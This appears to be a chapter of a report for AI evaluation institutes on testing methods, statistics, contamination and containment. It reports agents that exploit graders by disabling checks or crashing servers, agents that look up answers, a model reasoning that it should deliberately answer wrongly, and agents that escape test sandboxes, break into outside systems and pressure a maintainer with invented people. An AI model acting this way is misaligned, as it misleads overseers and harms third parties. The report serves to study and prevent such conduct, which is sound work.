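Tests also need to give the same answer when different institutes run them. In February 2025, the International Network published an exercise on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In its third joint exercise, dated July 17, 2025, the Network tried out tests of AI agents (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission took part. The aim this time was to improve methods, so the results don't name the models.

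One half of the exercise described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. Others tested for agent hijacking while the agent carried out an innocent request. In a third group, the request was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password. The agents' tools were simulated, so a payment tool could accept an order without moving any money.

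Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and the national teams helped translate the tasks and graded the agents' behaviour. The table gives the share of tasks each agent handled safely.

| Language and team reporting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English, as Canada reports it | 57% | 24% |
| English, as France reports it | 60% | 24% |
| Farsi, Canada | 47% | 21% |
| French, France | 51% | 35% |
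| Hindi, Singapore | 48% | 26% |

Canada found both models less safe in Farsi than in English. France found Model A less safe in French than in English, but Model B safer. Even the English score for Model A differs between the Canadian and French sections of the report, by about five tasks out of 156.

The design can't fully separate the effect of language from differences in grading, because each team graded its own language. If the French team was strict and the Canadian team, which graded Farsi, was lenient, the French and Farsi results would differ even if the agents behaved identically. Australia, Japan and Korea checked the English grades. Having every team grade the same English sample would show how much stricter some teams were than others. Each result also comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

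The Canadian team investigated why Model B unexpectedly scored better on safety in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The researchers concluded that the model was probably worse in Farsi at following an attacker's hidden instructions and at using the tools needed to carry them out. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An institute that reported only the safety score would have mistaken the model's weaker ability in Farsi for better protection against attacks.

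Combining different kinds of task in one score also hides differences between models, as the French team pointed out. If half the tasks are malicious and half harmless, a model that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does a model that competently does whatever it is asked. Testers should therefore report results for each kind of task separately.

The other half of the exercise covered cyber tasks. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public task sets, Intercode with 79 tasks and the harder Cybench with 40. Each model had ten attempts at a task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The teams then changed one setting at a time. With the original prompt, Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and Model F solved 56.5%.

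Faulty test environments make even that ranking uncertain. One prompt named a file that didn't exist under that name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. If every affected attempt had succeeded, Model F would have reached about 74% and Model E about 72%:

56.5 + 0.40 × 43.5 ≈ 73.9

67.5 + 0.13 × 32.5 ≈ 71.7.

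That is an extreme case, since the agents could still solve these tasks by other methods. But it is a good reason to have a person solve every task in the final environment before a model tries it.

The report also contains an error. Its detailed results show that Model E got worse at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, while Model F barely changed. Its list of key findings gives these results the other way round, and so does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The summaries probably swapped the two names, since several separate analyses in the report show that Model E was the sensitive one, so an official who read only the summaries would adjust the wrong model.

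The transcripts showed that the two models failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs with the original prompt, while Model E tended to repeat the same plan until it ran out of tokens. To decide whether a better set-up would help, testers need to know how a model failed, which a pass-or-fail grade doesn't show.

The partners have also worked in smaller groups. Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak sensitive data in customer service and office work, as Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes.

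### Getting the best performance out of a model

A model's score depends on how it is elicited, although some changes to the elicitation made little difference in the Network's exercise. The teams removed either the tool for running Python programs or the tool for typing commands. The models often worked around this, for example by starting Python from the command line, but they solved somewhat fewer tasks and used far more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model F's token use on Intercode rose about 120-fold. Under a tight token limit, a model could therefore seem incapable of a task when it only lacked a convenient tool.

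The exercise also found almost no benefit from doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, but that finding soon went out of date. Working with the security company Irregular, UK AISI found that models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. An institute that had stopped at 10 million would have wrongly reported that none of the models could do those tasks.

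Success in these tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 40% would take a budget of about 180 million tokens. The pattern cannot continue past 100%, and it may not hold outside cybersecurity.

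A weak test understates risk because attackers can keep going after the testers stop. They can spend months on one target, share prompts and buy more computing power. If the testers' agent fails because of a clumsy tool, a better one may appear online a week after the report. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the institute should publish the budget and tools used in the test.

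Testers can check whether a test understates a model's ability by plotting success against token budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, as it was for Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, the model can do better than the test shows. Running out of tokens is a less reliable sign. Model E used up its budget in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget hardly helped because the model was stuck repeating itself.

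Irregular suggests watching the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With invented figures for ten attempts at a task:

| Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 1 | $40 |
| $10 | 4 | $25 |
| $30 | 5 | $60 |

A budget of $10 gives the lowest cost per success, and UK AISI suggests that finding this minimum can get the most out of a model without overspending. This budget is sensible for judging what an ordinary criminal would pay. But a hostile government could easily spend $60, so an institute worried about such attackers should test at budgets well above $10.

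Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the prompts may work only on those tasks. AISI uses one set of tasks to develop the set-up and a separate set for the final test.

### How fast tests wear out

A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score close to 100%. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, reached that point in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

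The UK institute's collection of short cyber tasks has also nearly worn out. UK AISI rates each task by how long a human expert would need, using measured times for over a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest. It then works out a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which is about five and a half doublings away:

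log₂(720 ÷ 16) ≈ 5.5.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon doubled every eight months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would take nearly four years to reach the length of the longest task. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which reduced the projection to just over two years. Mythos Preview then solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

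The institute got those results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. Keeping the limit allows a fair comparison with older models, but it hides what the newest ones can do. The institute should keep the limit for tracking progress, use a much larger token budget for judging danger, and never cite results obtained under the limit as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

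Institutes need to start building a harder test well before the best models approach the maximum score on the current one. Once the best model passes about half the tasks, a replacement that takes a year to build may arrive too late. Running several older models on the new test then shows how its scores relate to those on the old test. The old test can still be useful for small or open-weight models, which may be months behind the best models.

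Models can also get a full score by finding the answers online. In the UK institute's study of cheating on cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the model most likely to search the internet for solutions, according to The Decoder. Testers who see a sudden jump in scores should read the successful transcripts before they announce a new capability.

### Keeping tests contained

Agents with internet access can download the tools that a real attacker would use, but they can also reach people and computers that have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

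- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension addresses the tests, but some of the actions came from internal use, where staff give Claude real work. An institute whose own staff use agents needs controls on that use too.

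More serious incidents had come to light in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The review missed a fourth incident because, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, the search for runs with internet access had overlooked a group of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. In all four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. A simple check could have caught this. Before each run, a program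 inside the test environment should try to reach an outside website, and the run should stop if the program connects.

The incident that led the UK institute to pause its riskiest cyber tests had a different cause. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

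In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look solvable to the agent only by going beyond the intended task. Agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain their behaviour. But impossible tasks seem to encourage overstepping, which is another reason to have a person solve every task beforehand. UK AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had thought models with safety training wouldn't need such instructions.

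The incident also made the measurements less reliable. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Repeated attempts are not independent measurements if later ones can build on earlier ones. Testers should wipe everything an agent can reach between runs, but this is nearly impossible on the open internet.

The UK institute noticed the problem when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It is now adding real-time monitoring of each test and will require staff to justify internet access for each one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar control, a classifier that recognises attempts to escape, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

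An agent with no internet access can't download ordinary tools, so it may score lower than a real attacker would. Testers can largely prevent this by copying the needed software and documents into the closed environment in advance. If a dangerous capability can be measured only with live access, the institute should allow connections to a short list of approved addresses and have someone watching who can stop the run.

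## Scoring results and checking that they are valid

UK AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview took over its simulated company network in three of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate of 30%, but also with many other rates. If the true rate were either 15% or 50%, about one in eight sets of ten attempts would contain exactly three successes.

### How much a few attempts can show

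Testers can express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which is a range from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice when there are few attempts. If a share p of n attempts succeeds, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For three successes in ten, this gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11% to 60%. An attacker would need an average of about nine attempts per takeover at 11%, and fewer than two at 60%.

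A more common formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading when a model never succeeds. After ten failures, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the task were impossible for the model. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 28%.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version of Mythos, which succeeded six times in ten, had outperformed the first. But the interval for six in ten is 31% to 83%, which overlaps a good deal with the first version's. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulated industrial attack is stronger evidence of progress. One genuine success is enough to prove that a model can complete a task, and no model had completed this one before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos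 becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Failures prove much less. Suppose an institute wants to be 95% confident that a model succeeds at a task less than 1% of the time. A model with a 1% success rate fails n times in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the institute needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ 299.

That is about 300 failures in a row on a single task. They would cost about $3,000 at $10 an attempt, the UK institute's average for long cyber tasks. After ten failures, evaluators should report "no successes in ten attempts" without claiming that the model can't do the task.

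### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

Testers often run each task several times and count every run as a separate result, but results from the same task tend to be similar. A model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, and a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail ten times for the same reason.

The correlation within tasks measures this resemblance. At 0, one attempt at a task gives no hint of how the next will end. At 1, all attempts at a task end the same way. With 100 tasks, ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 results carry as much information as

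1,000 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 182

independent ones. For a model that scores 50%, the margin of error is then about ±7 percentage points, while someone who treated all 1,000 results as independent would report ±3.

With the same correlation, an institute that can afford 1,000 attempts gets very different amounts of information depending on how it divides them:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Equivalent independent results |
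|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 40 | 25 | 77 |

More attempts at the same 100 tasks cannot raise the last column above 200. Adding new tasks is usually a better use of resources, although specialists have to write and check them, and a few repeats are still needed to measure how consistent the model is.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found this resemblance in real data. It took 50 answers from one small open model, Qwen3-8B, to each question on six benchmarks and split them at random into two blocks of 25. The questions the model usually got right in one block were mostly the ones it got right in the other, with a rank correlation of at least 0.85. Two single attempts would correlate less strongly than two blocks of 25, so testers should estimate the correlation from their own runs instead of using the 0.5 used here.

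Institutes run tests with repeated attempts at each task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK institute, the US centre and other organisations, describes a run of the 40 Cybench hacking tasks with ten attempts at each. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, those 400 results would give about as much information as 73 independent ones.

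### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

The right margin of error also depends on what the institute wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 technical report, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a particular test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. In the example of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, the margin is about ±2 points for benchmark accuracy and ±7 points for generalized accuracy, which has to allow for chance in which tasks were included in the test. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

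An institute that tests for misuse nearly always wants generalized accuracy, because criminals will attack computers other than the 100 in the test. Even the wider margin of error assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of some larger set, and no formula can correct for a test that leaves out phishing altogether.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. The US centre used a closely related method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. When NIST applied mixed models to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, it often got narrower uncertainty intervals than with simple averages. Mixed models require extra assumptions about the data, such as how difficulty varies between questions. Their estimates also help testers find questions that may be faulty, such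 as a supposedly easy question that every AI model fails.

These statistical models also separate inconsistent answers to the same question from differences in difficulty between questions. The AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some than on others. On the fallacy questions, a larger part of the variation came from different answers to the same question. An institute that wanted a more precise score would gain most from adding questions to the table set, while repeated attempts would help more on the fallacy set.

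On January 30, NIST announced a companion draft on the practical side of automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guidance document according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network's document does not cover how to interpret results, so an official who has to decide what a score means will also need NIST's statistical report.

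The Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. An institute with 100 tasks might then score its model on only 25. With ten attempts at each and the same correlation, the margin of error grows from ±7 points to about ±15. Separating the tasks is still worthwhile, but the loss of precision is a reason to build larger tests.

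The Network also wants evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A model that gets only 2% of the answers right will then score

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10 ≈ 0.12.

Most of that 12% is grading error. Scoring errors can also understate performance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in a set of tasks from the research group METR that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

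Preregistration, which the Network counts as good practice, means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before the model arrives. It protects against testers making comparisons until one shows a difference by chance. If two models are equally good and testers compare them in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift studies. It appeared on November 24 and is open for comment until February 22.

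### Best performance and reliable performance

The arithmetic of false alarms also works in an attacker's favour. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This holds only if the 5% applies to the attacker's own target. An average of 5% could also come from a model that always breaks into the same five computers out of 100 and never into the other 95, however many times it tries. An institute should therefore publish results for each task, or at least the share of tasks on which the model ever succeeded.

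Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of performance on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when credited with the best of several attempts. They averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants. The gap between best and consistent performance was under eight percentage points for the most reliable model and 80 for the least reliable.

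Some of the drop follows from the stricter standard alone. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for AI models than ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. So 86% is a poor estimate of how often a good model manages everyday tasks. The result does show that a near-perfect average can mislead anyone who needs every answer to be right.

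For misuse, the chance of at least one success usually matters most. A criminal who breaks into one company after 19 failures has still broken in. But this measure assumes the attacker can recognise a success and keep trying after failures. Someone attacking a poorly defended network can try again within minutes. If each failure sets off an alarm or uses up a month of laboratory work, the success rate on the first try becomes more important.

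When users need a model to be dependable, the institute should report how often it succeeds on every attempt at a task, and how serious its failures are. A hospital that has a model draft 1,000 letters a day at 97% accuracy will get 30 wrong ones, and it matters whether those contain a misspelt street name or the wrong dose.

Consistency scores are very sensitive to faulty tests. If a simulated customer gives an agent wrong information in 10% of conversations, even a perfect agent will pass all five attempts only 59% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of τ-Bench Airline, which tests how agents handle airline customers' requests, had led to the agents' consistency over five attempts being understated by nearly 50%. Several of the paper's contributors work at Princeton University, whose *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) includes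 its researchers' findings on agent reliability.

### Test material in the training data

All these calculations assume that the test measures the intended skill. A model trained on the test's questions and answers can score well without that skill. The usual sign of this contamination is a much higher score on published questions than on new questions of the same kind.

The check is to write new questions and compare, but the new ones may simply be harder. An older model, trained before anyone published either set, can correct for that. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the public questions and 75% on the new ones, while the older model scores 62% and 58%:

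(90 − 75) − (62 − 58) = 11 points of possible contamination.

With 400 questions in each set, the margin on this figure is about ±9 points, so the gap is probably real. If each set had only 100 questions, the margin would be ±17 points and the institute couldn't tell whether the gap was real.

In the US centre's tests, GLM-5.2 matched its American rivals on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions have been public for years, but not on the unpublished PortBench. Contamination could explain this difference, but the model could also be good at science and bad at rewriting programs. An institute would need to test it on new science questions to tell which.

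Keeping questions private reduces the risk. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their exam and published only about a fifth of them. That protection fails if testers send the questions to a developer's own servers.

NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps the test data from developers. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit AI models, and NIST tests them all in a closed environment with the same data and scoring. A public leaderboard names each model and gives its score with a measure of uncertainty.

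The programme opened with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the three tests use data on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that the tests are initially for large vision language models, which handle images as well as text. None of the tests measures a dangerous capability. NIST also warns against expecting similar results on other data and tasks.

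The design suits an institute without compulsory powers because data holders and developers both gain from volunteering. A hospital could learn which model reads its scans best without publishing them, and a developer gets a comparison that its rivals can't have trained for. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't secret. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

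Keeping test data secret also doesn't stop a developer from submitting many versions and advertising the best score. If 20 versions all have a true score of 70%, and each result has a standard error of three points, the highest result will average about 76%. Any programme of this kind should limit the number of submissions or publish all their scores.

### Agents that exploit the grader

Agents can also get a high score by cheating. CAISI, the US centre, counts it as cheating when a model solves a task through a loophole in the set-up, so that its success doesn't measure the intended skill. In 2025, CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and found two kinds of cheating. Some agents had looked up the solution, for example by searching the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges. Others had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by switching off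 the checks that their code was supposed to pass.

Most of the cheating rates were low. On Cybench, at least 0.3% of all attempts succeeded by cheating. On SWE-Bench Verified, the set of real software faults, 0.1% succeeded by looking up solutions and 0.2% by tricking the grader. But the rate was at least 4.8% on the centre's own version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a particular software flaw, because agents crashed the target server by flooding it with requests. If a model scored 20% on that test and cheated at that rate, nearly a quarter of its successes would be false.

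One sign of cheating is a success in suspiciously few steps. Another, which Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking for, is solving hard tasks while failing easier ones. Confirming the suspicion requires reading the transcript. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre built AI reviewers to do this. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and had people sort the real cases from the false alarms. The reviewers became much more reliable once they were given the intended solution. The centre also combines the verdicts of several AI reviewers, since any one of them will sometimes be wrong.

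The centre then changed its tests so that coding evaluations now run without an internet connection, while agents in cyber tests may install software and visit a short list of approved sites. For coding tasks, it also suggests adding checks that the agent can't see. If the visible check only tests a program on the number 7, an agent could write a program that always prints the right answer for 7. A hidden check using the number 12 would catch this.

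Some of the centre's own instructions were at fault. It had never told agents on Cybench not to look up solutions online. On CVE-Bench it had banned them from looking up more about the flaw, although a human expert would normally download and study the program's source code. The new instructions allow the source code, forbid published attacks, and warn that an agent will fail if it crashes the server without exploiting the named flaw. Changes like these also make scores easier to compare. The centre learned only by reading transcripts that it had been running SWE-Bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without.

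An institute should score such attempts as failures but report them separately. Flooding a server doesn't demonstrate skill at exploiting a particular flaw, but it still takes the server down, and a real attacker could use any method that worked.

### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with customers. It might refuse more often, follow rules more carefully or do worse on purpose. Careless test design can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues note that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, showed file locations that included the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

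The clearest sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark in its reasoning that this looks like one. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 worked out that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its final answer alone would not have revealed that it had considered this. These examples show that models can deliberately underperform, but not how often they do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that there is no established way yet to measure this unspoken awareness.

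Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test by running the same tasks twice, once with obvious hints of a test and once with the hints removed. Suppose that on 200 tasks the model fails 24 only when the hints are present and eight only when they are absent. If the hints made no difference, those 32 tasks should split about evenly, and luck would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may still respond to the version without hints as it would to a test.

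Another check is to train the model briefly on correct answers to similar tasks. A model that lacks a skill usually needs many examples to acquire it. If a few examples raise the score sharply, the model may already have had the skill, though it may also have scored low at first because it misunderstood the format.

Before suspecting a model of holding back, testers should rule out the ordinary causes of a low score. In the Cybench example from Dubois and colleagues, the model scored unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed it had sometimes declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for phrases such as "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. Broken tools are another common cause. In some of the agent tests that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures.

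### A model that changes after testing

A correct score can become outdated without anyone noticing. About a month after its first results on Mythos Preview, the UK institute published better results for a newer version. The institute knew the version had changed, but people who pay for access to a model often don't know when it changes.

Changes can also make a model worse. Besides compression, the Network lists faulty software for running the model and changes to a provider's settings as possible causes. Two companies may sell nominally the same model with different limits on how much text it can take in.

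To detect a change in a system, testers should run a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals with identical settings and look for a shift in the results. The set has to be fairly large, because an institute needs about 385 independent results from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the score from 60% to 50%. With 20 tasks and five attempts at each, it would miss most changes of that size. Testers should also expect some variation when nothing has changed, because providers process requests in batches and a model can give different answers even on its least random setting.

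The Network recommends recording the version and settings and keeping the complete logs, including those of any AI grader. If a score later changes, testers can regrade the saved answers to find out whether the model or the grader changed.

### What only the developer can check

An institute can find most cheating itself, because it ran the agents on its own computers and has the transcripts. Outsiders can also collect evidence about other threats to validity, but when a model is closed, its developer holds the information that would confirm or rule out those threats.

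| Question | Best check without the developer | What the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on the test? | Compare public questions with new ones | The training data |
| Did the model hold back? | Run the tasks with and without hints of a test | The full reasoning and the means to train the model further |
| Is this the model that the institute tested before? | Repeat a fixed set of tasks | A record of every change to the model, its instructions and its filters |
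| Did a filter or another model answer instead? | Look for sudden changes in style or ability | Logs of what handled each request |

If a model's weights can be downloaded, the institute can do most of these checks itself. It still can't see the training data, so contamination is as hard to prove as it is for a closed model.

When a developer says that it has searched its training data for the institute's questions, the institute should ask how it searched, how many questions it found and how the model scored without them. A search for exact matches will miss a question that someone translated into Chinese or reworded on a forum. If 30 of 200 questions turn up in the training data, and the model got 29 of those right and 119 of the other 170, its score falls from 74% to 70% when the 30 are removed. The institute also needs a way to request the search without revealing its secret questions.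 It could send the developer hashes of short passages, which match only if the same words appear in the training data, but these would miss translations too.

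## Assessing impacts on people and society

Suppose testers ask a health chatbot 20,000 questions about medicines and find that it gives the wrong dose 2% of the time. The margin of error is only about ±0.2 percentage points, but the testers still don't know how many people the chatbot will hurt. That depends on who can use it, what they ask, whether they follow the answer and what happens to them afterwards. NIST (2025) defines an impact as "a real-world failure or opportunity that results from risks", so good effects count as well as bad ones.

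### From capability to impact

Five links connect what a system can do with its effect on a population, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the system do, and what does it get wrong? | Capability tests |
| Access | Who can use it, at what price and with which safeguards? | Prices, download pages, tests of safeguards |
| Use | What do people do with it? | Usage data, surveys, field tests |
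| Consequence | What changes, compared with what would have happened anyway? | Experiments, incident reports, official statistics |
| Scale | How many people does this happen to? | User numbers, population surveys |

To continue with invented figures, say that 20 million adults have access to the health chatbot and 5% of them ask it about a dose once a year. Of those who get a wrong answer, 10% act on it without checking, and a fifth of that group fall ill:

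20,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 400 people a year.

Only the 2% comes from a test. The shares of people who ask, act and fall ill are guesses until somebody collects evidence. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 10,800. Testing another 100,000 questions would hardly narrow that range, but surveying people who had asked about doses might narrow it considerably.

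Even if the count of 400 is accurate, measuring the chatbot's impact requires comparing it with the number of people who would have fallen ill without the chatbot. If the same million people had searched the web instead and found a wrong dose 3% of the time, 600 would have fallen ill. In that case, the chatbot would have reduced the number of illnesses by 200.

### Studies that need no legal powers

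An institute without compulsory powers can choose from five designs. They differ mainly in what they compare and in how they tend to mislead.

| Design | Comparison | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with people | People randomly given the AI system, and people not given it | Participants use the system because researchers pay or tell them to |
| Field test | Realistic use, and a set standard or another system | Testers know that someone is watching and have little at stake |
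| Survey | Users and non-users, or the same population at two dates | Users differ from non-users, and people misremember |
| Incident monitoring | Reports before and after a release, per user | Many harms go unreported, and press attention produces more reports |
| Usage data | One period, country or type of use, and another | The data covers one company's customers and ends with the conversation |

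Random assignment is the best protection against blaming a system for something it didn't cause, and the biology uplift trial described earlier relied on it. But an experiment usually makes sure that people use the system, so it can't show how many would have chosen to use it otherwise.

Surveys can help an institute estimate how many people use an AI system. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults in three waves in March and April 2026 whether they had used Claude in the past week. The shares who said they had were 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3%. Claude was the only AI service in the survey with a statistically significant rise, but when researchers check several services, one may show such a rise by chance. An institute could rely more safely on the level, roughly 4%, than on the trend.

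Surveys are weaker evidence of AI's consequences. If 12% of chatbot users and 8% of other people lost money to fraud last year, chatbots may not be the reason, since their users may shop and bank online more. Surveying the same people before and after they start using a chatbot partly accounts for such differences.

Usage data records what people did, regardless of what they remember. Anthropic publishes some of its usage data in an Economic Index, which outsiders can analyse without asking permission. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used this data to study political conversations. It found that people get information from Claude but not recommendations, and that they seek more information near elections.

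Rare uses are hard to count even in very large samples. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. If one conversation in 10,000 was wrongly sorted into that last category, errors could account for all of them.

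A developer can also let outsiders study private data using their own questions. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot with several outside groups, including the evaluation organisation METR. The researchers choose what to count by writing a fixed set of questions, which Claude answers for each conversation in a sample. Anthropic chose the first partners partly because it already had relationships with them. An institute that wanted the same arrangement should ask to check a sample of Claude's answers against human judgement, as it would with any automatic grader.

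Neither kind of usage data shows what happened after the conversation. For example, a log may show that the system gave a wrong dose and the user thanked it, but it won't record whether the user took the medicine.

### NIST's ARIA programme

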